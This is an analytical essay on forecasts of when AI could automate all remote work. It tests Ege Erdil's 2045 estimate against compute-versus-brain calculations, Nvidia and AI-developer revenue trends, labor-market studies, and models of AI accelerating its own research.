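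Ranking tasks on one scale of difficulty is a more serious simplification. GATE doesn't distinguish between mental and physical work, and it lets AI replace a builder without robots. The paper acknowledges both points. Progress in robotics could lag far behind progress in software, and then an AI system that has passed 90% of the threshold on a logarithmic scale might do nearly all office work but hardly any construction. AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts avoid part of this problem by giving a separate date for software engineering.

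Erdil's account of task difficulty in the interview doesn't fit on a single scale. He expects AI to automate self-contained tasks first, the kind a company could give a contractor for two days. He expects it to struggle with work that depends on months of experience inside a firm, and with movement and perception, which evolution refined for far longer than mathematical ability. Most jobs combine these kinds of work. Mathematicians, for example, need to run long projects as well as calculate, and only the calculation is easy for AI.

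This mixing also means that the share of tasks AI can do overstates the share of jobs it can do. Suppose, for illustration, that each job consists of ten tasks drawn at random from GATE's list. When AI can do 90% of tasks, it can do all ten in only about 35% of jobs (0.9^10). Erdil's milestone, AI that can do any remote job, depends on the hardest task in the hardest job, so progress on the average task is weak evidence of when it will arrive.

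Golub's main concern was that GATE keeps ρ constant. An AI assistant that handles routine work makes an experienced professional more valuable, but a better one might replace or supervise that professional. He thought a changing ρ could overturn many of GATE's qualitative predictions, and he recommended a 2025 model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which the relationship between people and AI changes as AI improves.

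### Critics on both sides

Economists who doubt that AI will transform growth think GATE leaves out too many obstacles. Potlogea and Ho cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American output by less than 2% over ten years. Critics add that firms take time to adopt new technology, that physical work needs robots, and that companies with market power may restrict how much AI labor they sell.

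Potlogea and Ho reply that their model included Baumol effects, the skeptics' favorite obstacle, and that these effects were weaker than they had expected. Making tasks much harder to substitute for one another usually did not prevent a large acceleration. They also worry that anyone who keeps adding obstacles until the results look normal is forcing the result they want.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that bottlenecks alone will keep growth ordinary. In the formula above, a 2% rise in output corresponds to making only 1.2% of tasks free. Acemoglu's figure requires AI either to take over few tasks in ten years or to save little on the tasks it does. GATE can't settle whether either will happen, because it assumes how much compute each task needs. Its results hold up when Epoch varies the frictions, but every run shares that assumption.

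Some AI researchers have the opposite complaint, that GATE is too conservative. The model has no productivity growth outside AI, and AI never takes over the work of researchers. Automation speeds up research only by making the world richer, which gives the planner more to spend on research. A software-only singularity therefore can't happen in GATE unless the whole economy grows extremely fast, by over 1,000% a year according to Potlogea and Ho's estimate. Tadepalli's 2026 model lets AI speed up AI research directly.

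Erdil agreed that leaving out general research makes GATE conservative, but thought the omission mattered less than people in AI suppose. Labor earns 60 to 65% of the world's income, so multiplying the workforce raises output far more directly than research does. Formal research accounts for only part of productivity growth, which is itself only part of economic growth. He was also unsure that automating AI research would achieve much if researchers still had to wait for chips to run their experiments.

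Potlogea and Ho conclude that people should take explosive growth seriously without being sure of it. They think the probability that growth will exceed 30% a year this century should be put between 1% and 99%. Although the model is large, it can't support a much stronger conclusion.

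## Checking whether there is enough compute to run AI workers

Replacing workers takes many copies of a trained model running at once, and each copy needs hardware. If a developer trains a capable model with 10^30 physical FLOP over nine months, the training chips run at about 4×10^22 FLOP/s. If each copy needs as much computation as a human brain, which Erdil puts at 10^15 FLOP/s, those chips can then run about 40 million copies. A training run of 10^32 FLOP over the same period would leave enough chips for about 4 billion copies, roughly the size of the world's workforce. A shortage of inference compute therefore matters most if the training threshold is low, because AI could then be capable of the work years before there are enough chips to run the copies needed.

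A second argument for 2045 is based on this limit. Erdil expects the first AI systems that can do all remote work to need at least as much inference compute as the brains of the people who do it now, partly because models still need more examples than people to learn the same thing. His default date is when the world's AI inference compute passes the computing power of all human brains.

### Counting brains

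| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One brain | estimate | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| All brains | 10^15 × 8 billion people | about 10^25 FLOP/s |
| What a dollar buys in 2045 | price trend continued for 20 years | 3×10^20 FLOP |
| What a year's spending buys | $10 trillion × 3×10^20 | 3×10^33 FLOP |
| The same as a rate | divided by 3.2×10^7 seconds | about 10^26 FLOP/s |

The 2045 price of 3×10^20 FLOP per dollar is for 16-bit arithmetic and is comparable to a rental price, since it counts all the operations a dollar buys. If FLOP per dollar grows by 30% a year, that corresponds to 1.6×10^18 in 2025. Renting an H100 for about $2.30 an hour gives the same figure, so the 2025 starting point is reasonable.

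The result is ten times what is needed to match all human brains. On Erdil's figures, $1 trillion a year would be enough in 2045, and the four largest buyers planned to spend $725 billion in 2026. If spending instead rises steadily to $10 trillion in 2045, AI compute passes 10^25 FLOP/s in about 2039. The six years between then and 2045 are in effect a margin in case AI uses compute less efficiently than brains do. Erdil says only that it is unclear which will be more efficient.

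### The chips installed so far

An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so on these figures one H100-equivalent matches the computing power of one brain. Erdil estimated that all Nvidia data-center chips at the end of 2024 provided about 4×10^21 FLOP/s, equivalent to 4 million brains. Epoch AI's later estimates of quarterly sales add up to about 4.7 million H100-equivalents, which roughly agrees with his figure.

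Nvidia and its competitors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as they had recently, the total reached about 40 million by the end of September 2026, with roughly 31 million running. Some suppliers grew much faster. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled its shipments in a single quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

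Forty million H100-equivalents is about 4×10^22 FLOP/s, which is ten times the Nvidia figure for 2024 but only 1/250 of the compute of all human brains. If this stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would match all human brains in about six years, in 2032.

These counts are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, leaves out smaller manufacturers and doesn't subtract retired chips. Most of its estimates for particular chips have a range of about a factor of two. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. On the other hand, Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents, accounting for memory and the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A count of FLOP/s may therefore miss part of the recent growth in capacity.

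It is also possible to leave brains out and count tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if all of them had run Kimi K2.6, a capable open model. Those chips were about 40% of the total stock, or 8 million brains on Erdil's figures. The answer depends heavily on how much text the model has to read before it writes:

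| Input for every 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second, worldwide | Simultaneous users at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The last column is found by division, using the minimum speed that Epoch assumed users would accept. The result is within a factor of two of the brain count for the longest inputs, which are typical of some agents, and 70 times the brain count for the shortest. None of these users would have a complete remote worker, since Kimi K2.6 can't do every remote job.

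### How many years each assumption is worth

The dates below come from the same calculation with different inputs. In the first column of dates, spending grows about 15% a year to $10 trillion in 2045. In the second, it reaches $10 trillion in 2031 and stays there. Chips improve by 30% a year in both. The figure of one billion remote workers is an illustrative assumption.

| What AI compute has to match | FLOP/s needed | $10 trillion in 2045 | $10 trillion in 2031 |
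|---|---|---|---|
| All people, at 10^14 FLOP/s each | 10^24 | 2034 | 2030 |
| All people, at 10^15 | 10^25 | 2039 | 2036 |
| All people, at 10^16 | 10^26 | 2045 | 2045 |
| A billion remote workers, at 10^15 | 10^24 | 2034 | 2030 |
| The same, counting only working hours | 2×10^23 | 2030 | 2028 |

If spending rises slowly, changing the estimate of the brain's compute by a factor of ten moves the date by about six years. If spending reaches $10 trillion fourteen years earlier, the central date moves by only three years, because once spending levels off, better chips take almost nine years to increase compute by each further factor of ten.

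Changing other assumptions moves the central date less. If chips kept improving at 49% a year, their recent rate, the central date would be 2036 instead of 2039. If developers kept half their compute for research and training, it would be 2041. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between that work and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

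The choice of whom to count matters more. Erdil argues from the compute of people who do remote work, but then compares AI with every brain on Earth, including those of children and farmers. The last two rows fit his argument better, and the last one also adjusts for working hours, since a person works about 2,000 hours a year while a chip can run for all 8,760. In these rows, there is enough compute by 2030 to 2034 even if spending rises slowly. The brain count gives 2045 only if AI is far less efficient than a brain, roughly 100 times less for a billion remote workers.

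### Revenue per chip

Erdil had evidence that AI was not much more productive than people for a given amount of compute. In April 2025 he estimated the AI industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars a year and the supply of compute in the low millions of H100-equivalents. That comes to about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, close to world output per person. He said the figure had not grown since ChatGPT was released, even though models had become much more capable. He saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase before AI automates the whole economy, and would not have been surprised if the figure fell before 2030.

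A comparison for 2026 requires an estimate of how many chips each developer uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic had 1.19 million. In May 2026, it thought both might quadruple their computing power during the year. The table assumes that by the third quarter they had three to four times as much as in December. The revenue figures are third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

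| | Annualized revenue | H100-equivalents | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $67 billion | 3.6 to 4.8 million | $14,000 to $19,000 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 5.2 to 7 million | $6,000 to $8,000 |
| Both | $107 billion | 8.8 to 11.7 million | $9,000 to $12,000 |

Together the two companies still earn close to $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent. But Anthropic's figure has about doubled in nine months or less, from $7,600 at the end of 2025, when its revenue was $9 billion a year. The chip counts exclude chips that cloud companies use to sell the same models. Epoch AI thinks including them would add roughly 25% to each developer's compute, which would lower the ratios by about a fifth.

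Erdil used a broader ratio, dividing all AI revenue by all AI chips. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue alone is about $3,400 for each of the 31 million H100-equivalents running worldwide. The industry would need about $310 billion a year to reach $10,000 per H100-equivalent. Erdil's starting figure was probably also too high. Epoch later estimated that chip companies had sold between 6 and 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024, and $30 billion of revenue divided by that number is about $4,500 each.

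So he has been right that revenue per chip would not jump, at least for the two largest developers combined. A fall in revenue per chip looks less likely than it did when he wrote. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. It also found signs that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year while the capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold. Anthropic's growth shows that one company can earn much more from each chip long before AI has automated the economy.

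### Falling prices and harder tasks

One objection to counting brains is that AI doesn't have to work the way a brain does. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on a test has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers caused some of this drop. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to remove both effects and estimated that inference itself becomes 3 to 10 times more efficient each year, though they describe the work as unfinished.

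At such rates, a shortage of compute would not last long. If a model that could do any remote job appeared now and needed one H100-equivalent per worker, the chips now running could replace 31 million people, about a thirtieth of the assumed billion. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improved 3-fold a year, there would be enough compute to replace the full billion in under two years. If the stock grew only 30% a year and efficiency did not improve, it would take 13 years.

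Erdil replies that the small amount of compute AI needs for old tasks is a poor guide to how much it will need for new ones. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at the kind of research done by Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. He expects this speed advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that human brains evolved to do well, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Reasoning models and agents already generate many tokens for each answer or action.

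The token estimates support him on one point. With the same chips and model, increasing the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts output 40-fold, so an agent that has to keep a large project in context needs far more compute than a chatbot answering a short question.

Spending on agents has also become large. Epoch AI notes that some Apple engineers may reportedly use up to $300 of tokens a day. That would be about $75,000 over 250 working days. Epoch AI also found that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use at list prices was recently doubling about every month. But these figures are weak evidence that newly automated tasks cost more, because they measure spending per person or in total, not per completed task. They would also rise if every task got cheaper and people gave agents many more of them.

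Even if new tasks are expensive to automate at first, they may not stay expensive. If efficiency rises 3-fold to 10-fold a year, a task that costs 100 times too much to automate becomes affordable in two to four years. For high costs to delay automation by decades, those gains would have to slow sharply, as Erdil expects software gains to do once growth in compute slows.

Another objection is that scarce AI workers would go first to the jobs where they are worth most. Erdil accepts this advantage, and also that a developer can train a model once and copy it many times. But he replies that both advantages already existed in 2025 and hadn't raised revenue per chip above what an average person produces. Anthropic's recent revenue weakens this argument.

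The chips running in September 2026 would be just enough to run one AI worker for each of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, who are among the best-paid workers. This assumes that each AI worker needs one H100-equivalent and that nobody uses the chips for anything else. The supply looks tighter when measured in tokens. Epoch AI estimates that if every engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The Blackwell chips of late 2025 could produce only 500 million a second with the longest inputs.

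## Using revenue and economic data to measure the remaining distance

In his April 2025 essay, Erdil puts another argument ahead of the brain count, one that doesn't require estimating the compute threshold. He starts with current AI revenue, sets a level it could reach only if AI did all remote work, and asks how long that growth would take.

### Why Erdil extrapolates revenue

Erdil thinks most people with short timelines extrapolate a trend without saying which one. They see how far AI has come in five years, feel that not much is left, and conclude that a few more years will be enough. But no benchmark measures the ability to do remote work, and nobody knows how impressive a system has to be before it can do all of it. Statisticians do measure labor's share of the American economy, but extrapolating that would put full automation at least a century away.

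Revenue avoids some of the problems with using test scores to measure the remaining distance. Revenue and wages are both in dollars, so a forecaster can compare AI's current revenue directly with the wages paid for human labor. Customers also notice when a system that does well on tests is little help at work. In a March 2025 conversation with Barnett, Erdil gave the example of Anthropic's model Claude playing the video game Pokémon Red. Claude had been trained on so many guides to the game that it could probably have advised a stuck human player, yet it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave. Erdil thought AI had improved much more slowly at this kind of practical competence than at mathematics, and that the economy pays far more for practical competence.

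He considers Nvidia's revenue the best series to use. Nvidia publishes accounts every quarter and sells to the large technology companies as well as AI developers.

### A finish line of $20 trillion a year

The finish line is the wage bill for jobs that people could do from home. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman sorted American occupations this way in 2020 and found that such jobs pay 46% of all wages. Labor receives about 60% of US output, so the American part is

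0.46 × 0.60 × $27 trillion = about $7.4 trillion a year

The $27 trillion is the output that Erdil's other figures imply. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives $30 trillion. Remote jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries, so Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion, using his own judgment for the size of the cut.

A wage bill is only a rough guide to what sellers of AI would earn. If competition pushed the price of AI work down to a tenth of the wage, and employers bought no more work than they do now, full automation would bring in $2 trillion. Erdil can answer this with his brain count, which implies that such AI will at first be expensive to run. The revenue argument then depends on that count, so it is not separate evidence for 2045.

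Nvidia would also collect only part of the $20 trillion, because developers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers have to earn something too. But if wages rise 5% a year, the threshold would double to $40 trillion in 14 years.

### Three ways to extend the trend

When Erdil wrote, Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was about $39 billion, or $157 billion a year. Reaching $20 trillion from there takes seven doublings. He considered three paths:

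| Path | Rule | Time to $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | every doubling takes about 1.1 years | 7 to 8 years |
| Slowing growth | the growth rate falls 30% with each doubling | 29 to 34 years |
| Linear growth | annualized revenue rises $20 billion every quarter | about 250 years |

Erdil gives 7 to 8 years for the first path and "centuries" for the third. The figures for the slowing path come from applying his rule to a first doubling of 1.1 years. If the growth rate falls 30%, the next doubling takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as long. Write d for the length of the first doubling, n for the number of doublings and r for 1.43. If growth drops in steps, once after each doubling, the total time is

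d × (1 + r + r² + … ), with n terms

which comes to 29 years. If growth declines continuously, the total is

d × (rⁿ − 1) / ln r

which comes to 34 years. The continuous version is longer because growth starts to slow during the first doubling.

Erdil rejected the linear path as too pessimistic, even though it matched Nvidia's growth since early 2023, and treated the middle path as the most plausible. He wrote that the exact figure of 30% didn't matter for his conclusion, because any slowdown on top of the exponential trend would produce a forecast of several decades. That claim is too strong, since in the stepped version a slowdown of 10% per doubling gives 11 years and one of 20% gives 17. Only a slowdown of about 24% gives his median of 20 years.

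### How well the dot-com comparison fits

Erdil uses the internet industry as his example of a sudden slowdown. Its worldwide revenue rose from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, but was below $10 trillion in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, he counts at most two doublings since 2000, compared with ten in the 1990s.

The estimate of two doublings may be slightly low. Growing from $800 billion to $10 trillion takes 3.6 doublings, and inflation accounts for 0.9 of them, because American consumer prices have risen about 1.9-fold since 2000. If today's revenue is close to $10 trillion, it has doubled about 2.7 times after inflation, and growth has still slowed roughly tenfold.

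The comparison supports the idea that growth can slow sharply, but it fits the 30% rule badly. If the growth rate had fallen 30% with each doubling, fitting ten doublings into ten years would have required the first to take about six weeks and the last about three years. Erdil instead describes a decade of very fast growth and then a sudden drop.

Taking the comparison literally would therefore give a different forecast. In 2000, internet revenue was about 2.4% of world output, and the same share today would be $2.5 trillion. Nvidia's revenue was running at about $460 billion a year in late 2026, so at constant growth it would reach $2.5 trillion in 2029. If growth then slowed tenfold, the remaining three doublings to $20 trillion would take about 29 years, until the late 2050s.

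AI probably has more room to grow than the internet did. Internet companies mostly competed for existing spending on shopping and advertising, while AI companies can compete for wages, a much larger sum. Erdil agrees that AI could escape the limits that stopped the dot-com boom, but only once automation is already broad. The internet is also a single industry, picked because it slowed down, so it can't show how much growth usually falls with each doubling.

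### Nvidia's revenue since the forecast

Nvidia's growth has sped up since Erdil wrote. The figures for the first four quarters in the table come from the company's own results, including NVIDIA (2025), and the latest comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The last column is the increase over the previous quarter, multiplied by four to match Erdil's measure.

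| Quarter ending | Revenue | Growth over a year | Rise in annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 62% | $41 billion |
| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | 73% | $44 billion |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | 85% | $54 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 106% | $58 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 103% | $78 billion |

Growth since early 2025 has been faster than linear. Linear growth would have put the figure in the last column near $20 billion, and the actual figure is almost four times that.

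Revenue has also grown faster than on Erdil's slowing path, which would have put it at $94 to $105 billion in the latest quarter, up 57 to 66% in a year. Actual revenue is close to the roughly $119 billion that constant growth would have given, though the three quarterly figures are near enough to one another that a single bad year could change this result.

The same calculation can be rerun from the July quarter, when annualized revenue was $385 billion, 5.7 doublings short of $20 trillion. At 106% growth a year, revenue doubles every 0.96 years. It would reach $20 trillion in about 5.5 years with constant growth, and in 15 to 18 years with the 30% slowdown, depending on whether growth falls in steps or continuously.

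The November results shorten this slightly. Annualized revenue of $463 billion leaves 5.4 doublings, which would take 5.3 years at constant growth and 14 to 16 years with the slowdown. If revenue instead rose by the same amount each year as it did last year, it would take about 83 years, down from 250.

### What the rerun means for 2045

Under the 30% rule, revenue would reach $20 trillion in the 2050s if projected from early 2025, but between 2040 and 2043 if projected from October 2026. The date moved because the rule assumes an immediate slowdown that hasn't happened, so each new projection starts from higher revenue with growth still at full speed. If growth holds for two more doublings, until late 2028, and then slows by 30% with each doubling, revenue would reach $20 trillion in 2034 or 2035.

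On this measure, full labor automation around 2045 now requires growth to start slowing immediately, by about a third with each doubling. That is still possible, and Nvidia itself expects some slowdown. Its forecast for the current quarter implies growth of about 96% for the fiscal year ending in January 2027, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects about 75% for the year after. Those figures imply a slowdown of just under 20% per doubling, although Nvidia had forecast only about 70% before raising its estimate.

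The next table shows the calendar year in which Nvidia would reach different finish lines, starting from the October 2026 quarter. Where a cell has two years, the earlier one assumes a stepped slowdown and the later one a continuous slowdown.

| Finish line | Why someone might choose it | No slowdown | 20% per doubling | 30% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | AI work costs a tenth of the wage | 2028 | 2029 | 2029 |
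| $7 trillion | Nvidia gets about a third of AI revenue | 2030 | 2032 | 2033 to 2035 |
| $20 trillion | Erdil's estimate | 2032 | 2036 to 2037 | 2040 to 2043 |
| $40 trillion | wages double in the meantime | 2033 | 2039 to 2040 | 2047 to 2051 |

The choice of endpoint matters as much as the slowdown. Nvidia could reach the $2 trillion level on investors' money alone, so that row is not a forecast that AI will do all remote work by 2029. It shows that the method can establish little unless AI labor sells for close to the wage it replaces.

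### Chip sales and paid work

Nvidia's customers buy chips because they expect revenue later, so its sales partly reflect investors' expectations. Its annualized revenue is more than four times that of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Nvidia also supports some of this demand with guarantees, which Tom's Hardware reports could cost it up to $118 billion, including $105 billion of credit support for an Ohio data center campus that will serve OpenAI. The company plans to raise prices in its next fiscal year.

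*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes investors' growing doubts about the returns on AI investment. If they lost confidence, Nvidia's revenue could fall even while customers kept using AI more each month. Conversely, chip sales have probably outpaced the useful work done with AI for some time.

AI developers' revenue from customers is a closer measure of the work AI does. Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it had to publish its accounts before listing its shares. OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures come from anonymous sources.

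| Company | Period | Revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | $41 million | prospectus |
| | 2024 | $386 million | prospectus |
| | 2025 | $4.59 billion | prospectus |
| | first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | prospectus |
| | third quarter of 2026 | about $17 billion | the company |
| OpenAI | third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | unnamed source, unconfirmed |
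| | annualized, end of September | close to $50 billion | chief financial officer |
| | annualized, end of November | $50 billion | unnamed sources, unconfirmed |

The prospectus figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and the third-quarter figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two annualized figures for OpenAI come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

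An annualized figure scales revenue from a short period up to a year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, notes that the period can be a quarter, a month or a single day, and that OpenAI wouldn't say how it calculates its own figure. This helps explain why some reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion and others at almost $50 billion. A source in a Reuters report carried by The Irish Times, *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026), attributed the gap mainly to an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting, which includes sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon. OpenAI normally leaves those sales out.

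The difference makes Anthropic's revenue look slightly higher. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of the revenue from sales made through them, and those sales made up half its revenue in 2025. If they still do, subtracting the partners' share would lower its revenue by about 8%.

Both companies' growth has become less steady. Anthropic's revenue rose more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 and about 47% in the third, a rate that would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year. OpenAI's rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, then apparently stayed flat for two months and fell nearly 20% short of an internal target. The Journal's sources blamed a poorly received model, GPT-6.2. Two flat months after a weak product launch are weak evidence about the next twenty years, but they are the first sign in these figures of the slowdown Erdil expected.

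OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $107 billion a year is 7.5 doublings short of $20 trillion. OpenAI has roughly tripled its revenue each year, and if both companies did so from now on, they would reach $20 trillion in under five years. With the 30% slowdown, they would take 21 to 24 years, until 2047 to 2051. Revenue therefore gives almost the same date as chip sales if growth never slows, but a date up to a decade later if it does, because it needs about two more doublings than chip sales.

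Erdil's 2045 forecast falls between the dates from the two paths in which growth slows. But that agreement depends on growth starting to slow in late 2026, and on a threshold for full automation that could be off several-fold.

### What employers have done with AI so far

Revenue shows that customers think AI is worth paying for. Surveys, payroll records and output data can show whether AI is changing how much work people do.

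The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they have used AI recently. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported that the share answering yes to the same question had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, it would take 13 years for every firm to answer yes. The survey measures how widely firms use AI, but it barely measures how much of their work AI does. A bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a software company that has handed most of its coding to agents, so every firm could be using AI long before full automation.

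Anthropic's customer figures are a better guide to how heavily companies use AI. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. These customers include over half of the Fortune 500, and about 250 of them spent at least $10 million. Large companies have plainly not been slow to try AI, but $100,000 is roughly what one skilled American employee costs, and most Fortune 500 companies employ thousands of people.

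Productivity statistics divide output by hours worked, so any large effect of AI should eventually show up in them, but they are not yet useful for distinguishing between the rival forecasts. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is about 0.1% of world output. Even if customers gained three times what they paid, output would be only 0.3% higher, and that gain would have built up over several years. American productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI. Data center construction also adds to measured output, whether or not anyone uses the buildings.

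The statistics may also lag. Firms that adopt a new general-purpose technology first spend money on retraining and reorganizing. This spending counts as a cost, but the new ways of working it produces don't count as an asset. As a result, measured productivity is too low early on and too high later, a pattern the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the "productivity J-curve".

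### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of an effect on employment comes from Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who use records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They group workers by age and by how much of their occupation AI could do, then compare changes in employment across groups. In their August 2026 update, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement of workers.

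AI is a plausible cause, because junior staff do many of the self-contained tasks that it handles best. Other possible explanations are the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic, and a change in US tax law that made software development more expensive. Each of these would especially affect young programmers. The first version of the study, in 2025, compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects a whole company equally, and found a similar pattern outside technology firms. Neither check rules out the possibility that firms decided to save money by hiring fewer juniors, regardless of what AI can do.

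Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would have replaced only a small amount of labor. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 7% of jobs and a fifth of those jobs are in the most exposed group, a 19% shortfall would be under 0.3% of all employment. The study is better evidence about which workers AI affects first than about how soon it will affect the rest.

### More code, fewer extra products

The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied how much of AI's effect on individual tasks carries through to finished products. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to an article MIT Sloan published in September 2026. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

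A simple calculation shows how both numbers can be right. Suppose writing code takes a share s of the work needed for a release, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when s is about 36%. That estimate treats the highest figure for coding as typical, so the true share could be larger. If 36% is right, even instant and free coding would raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and fix what goes wrong.

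The result is strong evidence that speeding up one task is a poor measure of how close AI is to doing a whole job. The missing downloads point to a further limit, since software nobody wants adds little to the economy, however cheap it is to make. But the study covers a period when AI mostly helped people write code. Agents that also test and maintain software would relax the limit it found.

### Whether small effects mean a long way to go

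One reading of this evidence is that AI has hardly begun to automate work. OpenAI and Anthropic earn about half a percent of Erdil's $20 trillion, and few jobs have disappeared. If today's models could do most remote jobs for less than the wage, someone should be making a lot of money using them that way. Established companies may be slow to reorganize, but new ones can build around AI from the start and pay for it by the token, with no long commitment. New companies haven't undercut established ones across most office work, which is good evidence that current AI can't yet do most whole jobs.

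The opposing view is that the economic data lag behind what AI can do. Employers need time to test a new system and change how they work, and researchers need more time to collect and publish the results. Studies published in 2026 therefore often describe models from 2025. Employment might also barely move until AI can do nearly every task in a job. The effects on employment would probably be small ten years before full automation of remote work, but they might still be small three years before it.

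The first view is right about present systems, but, as the second holds, this does little to help date full automation. Revenue is more useful because analysts can compare its growth with a stated path every quarter, and so far that growth suggests a faster path than Erdil's. If revenue reaches $20 trillion between 2040 and 2043, and employers take five years to buy the work after AI becomes able to do it, AI would have had that ability between 2035 and 2038.

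## Deciding how much AI could speed up its own development

The forecasts so far leave out AI taking over AI research, the possibility that shortens timelines most. AI systems would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more of these systems, or more capable ones, and those would find the next improvements sooner. If each round came faster than the last, progress would accelerate without new hardware. Erdil calls this a software-only singularity. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes it from other feedback loops in AI development.

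### Returns to research effort

Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the supply of AI researchers has to grow faster than the difficulty. Economists compare the two with the return to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, every doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce. Leaving aside work that researchers duplicate, each doubling of efficiency then takes

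2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

| Return r | Length of the first four doublings, in months |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.07 | 12, 11.5, 11, 10.5 |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

Progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, but not necessarily quickly. In this example, progress becomes ten times as fast after about three years if r is 2, and after about 20 years if r is 1.07.

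Tadepalli reached his central estimate of 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. His 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. The earlier central estimates he lists range from 0.83 for computer chess, in a study Erdil co-wrote, to 1.89 for language models. Such estimates remain ambiguous, as Besiroglu had earlier told Patel.

Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep people from becoming the bottleneck. He estimated this speed from time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and data on how long the tasks take people. Each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work left to people. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the required 1.

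Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this figure is not the probability of a software-only singularity. His model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which is central to Erdil's doubts.

### Replacing experiments with thought

On a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers could multiply while the compute for their experiments stayed the same. How much this would slow them depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and experimental compute. For illustration, give the two inputs equal weight and keep compute fixed. With n times as much research labor, progress speeds up by a factor of

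((1 + n^ρ) / 2)^(1/ρ)

where ρ comes from the elasticity in the same way as in GATE.

| Elasticity | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labor | Speed-up from unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | none | none |
| 0.6 (GATE's default for tasks) | 2.9-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 0.83 | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | no limit |
| 2.58 | 330-fold | no limit |

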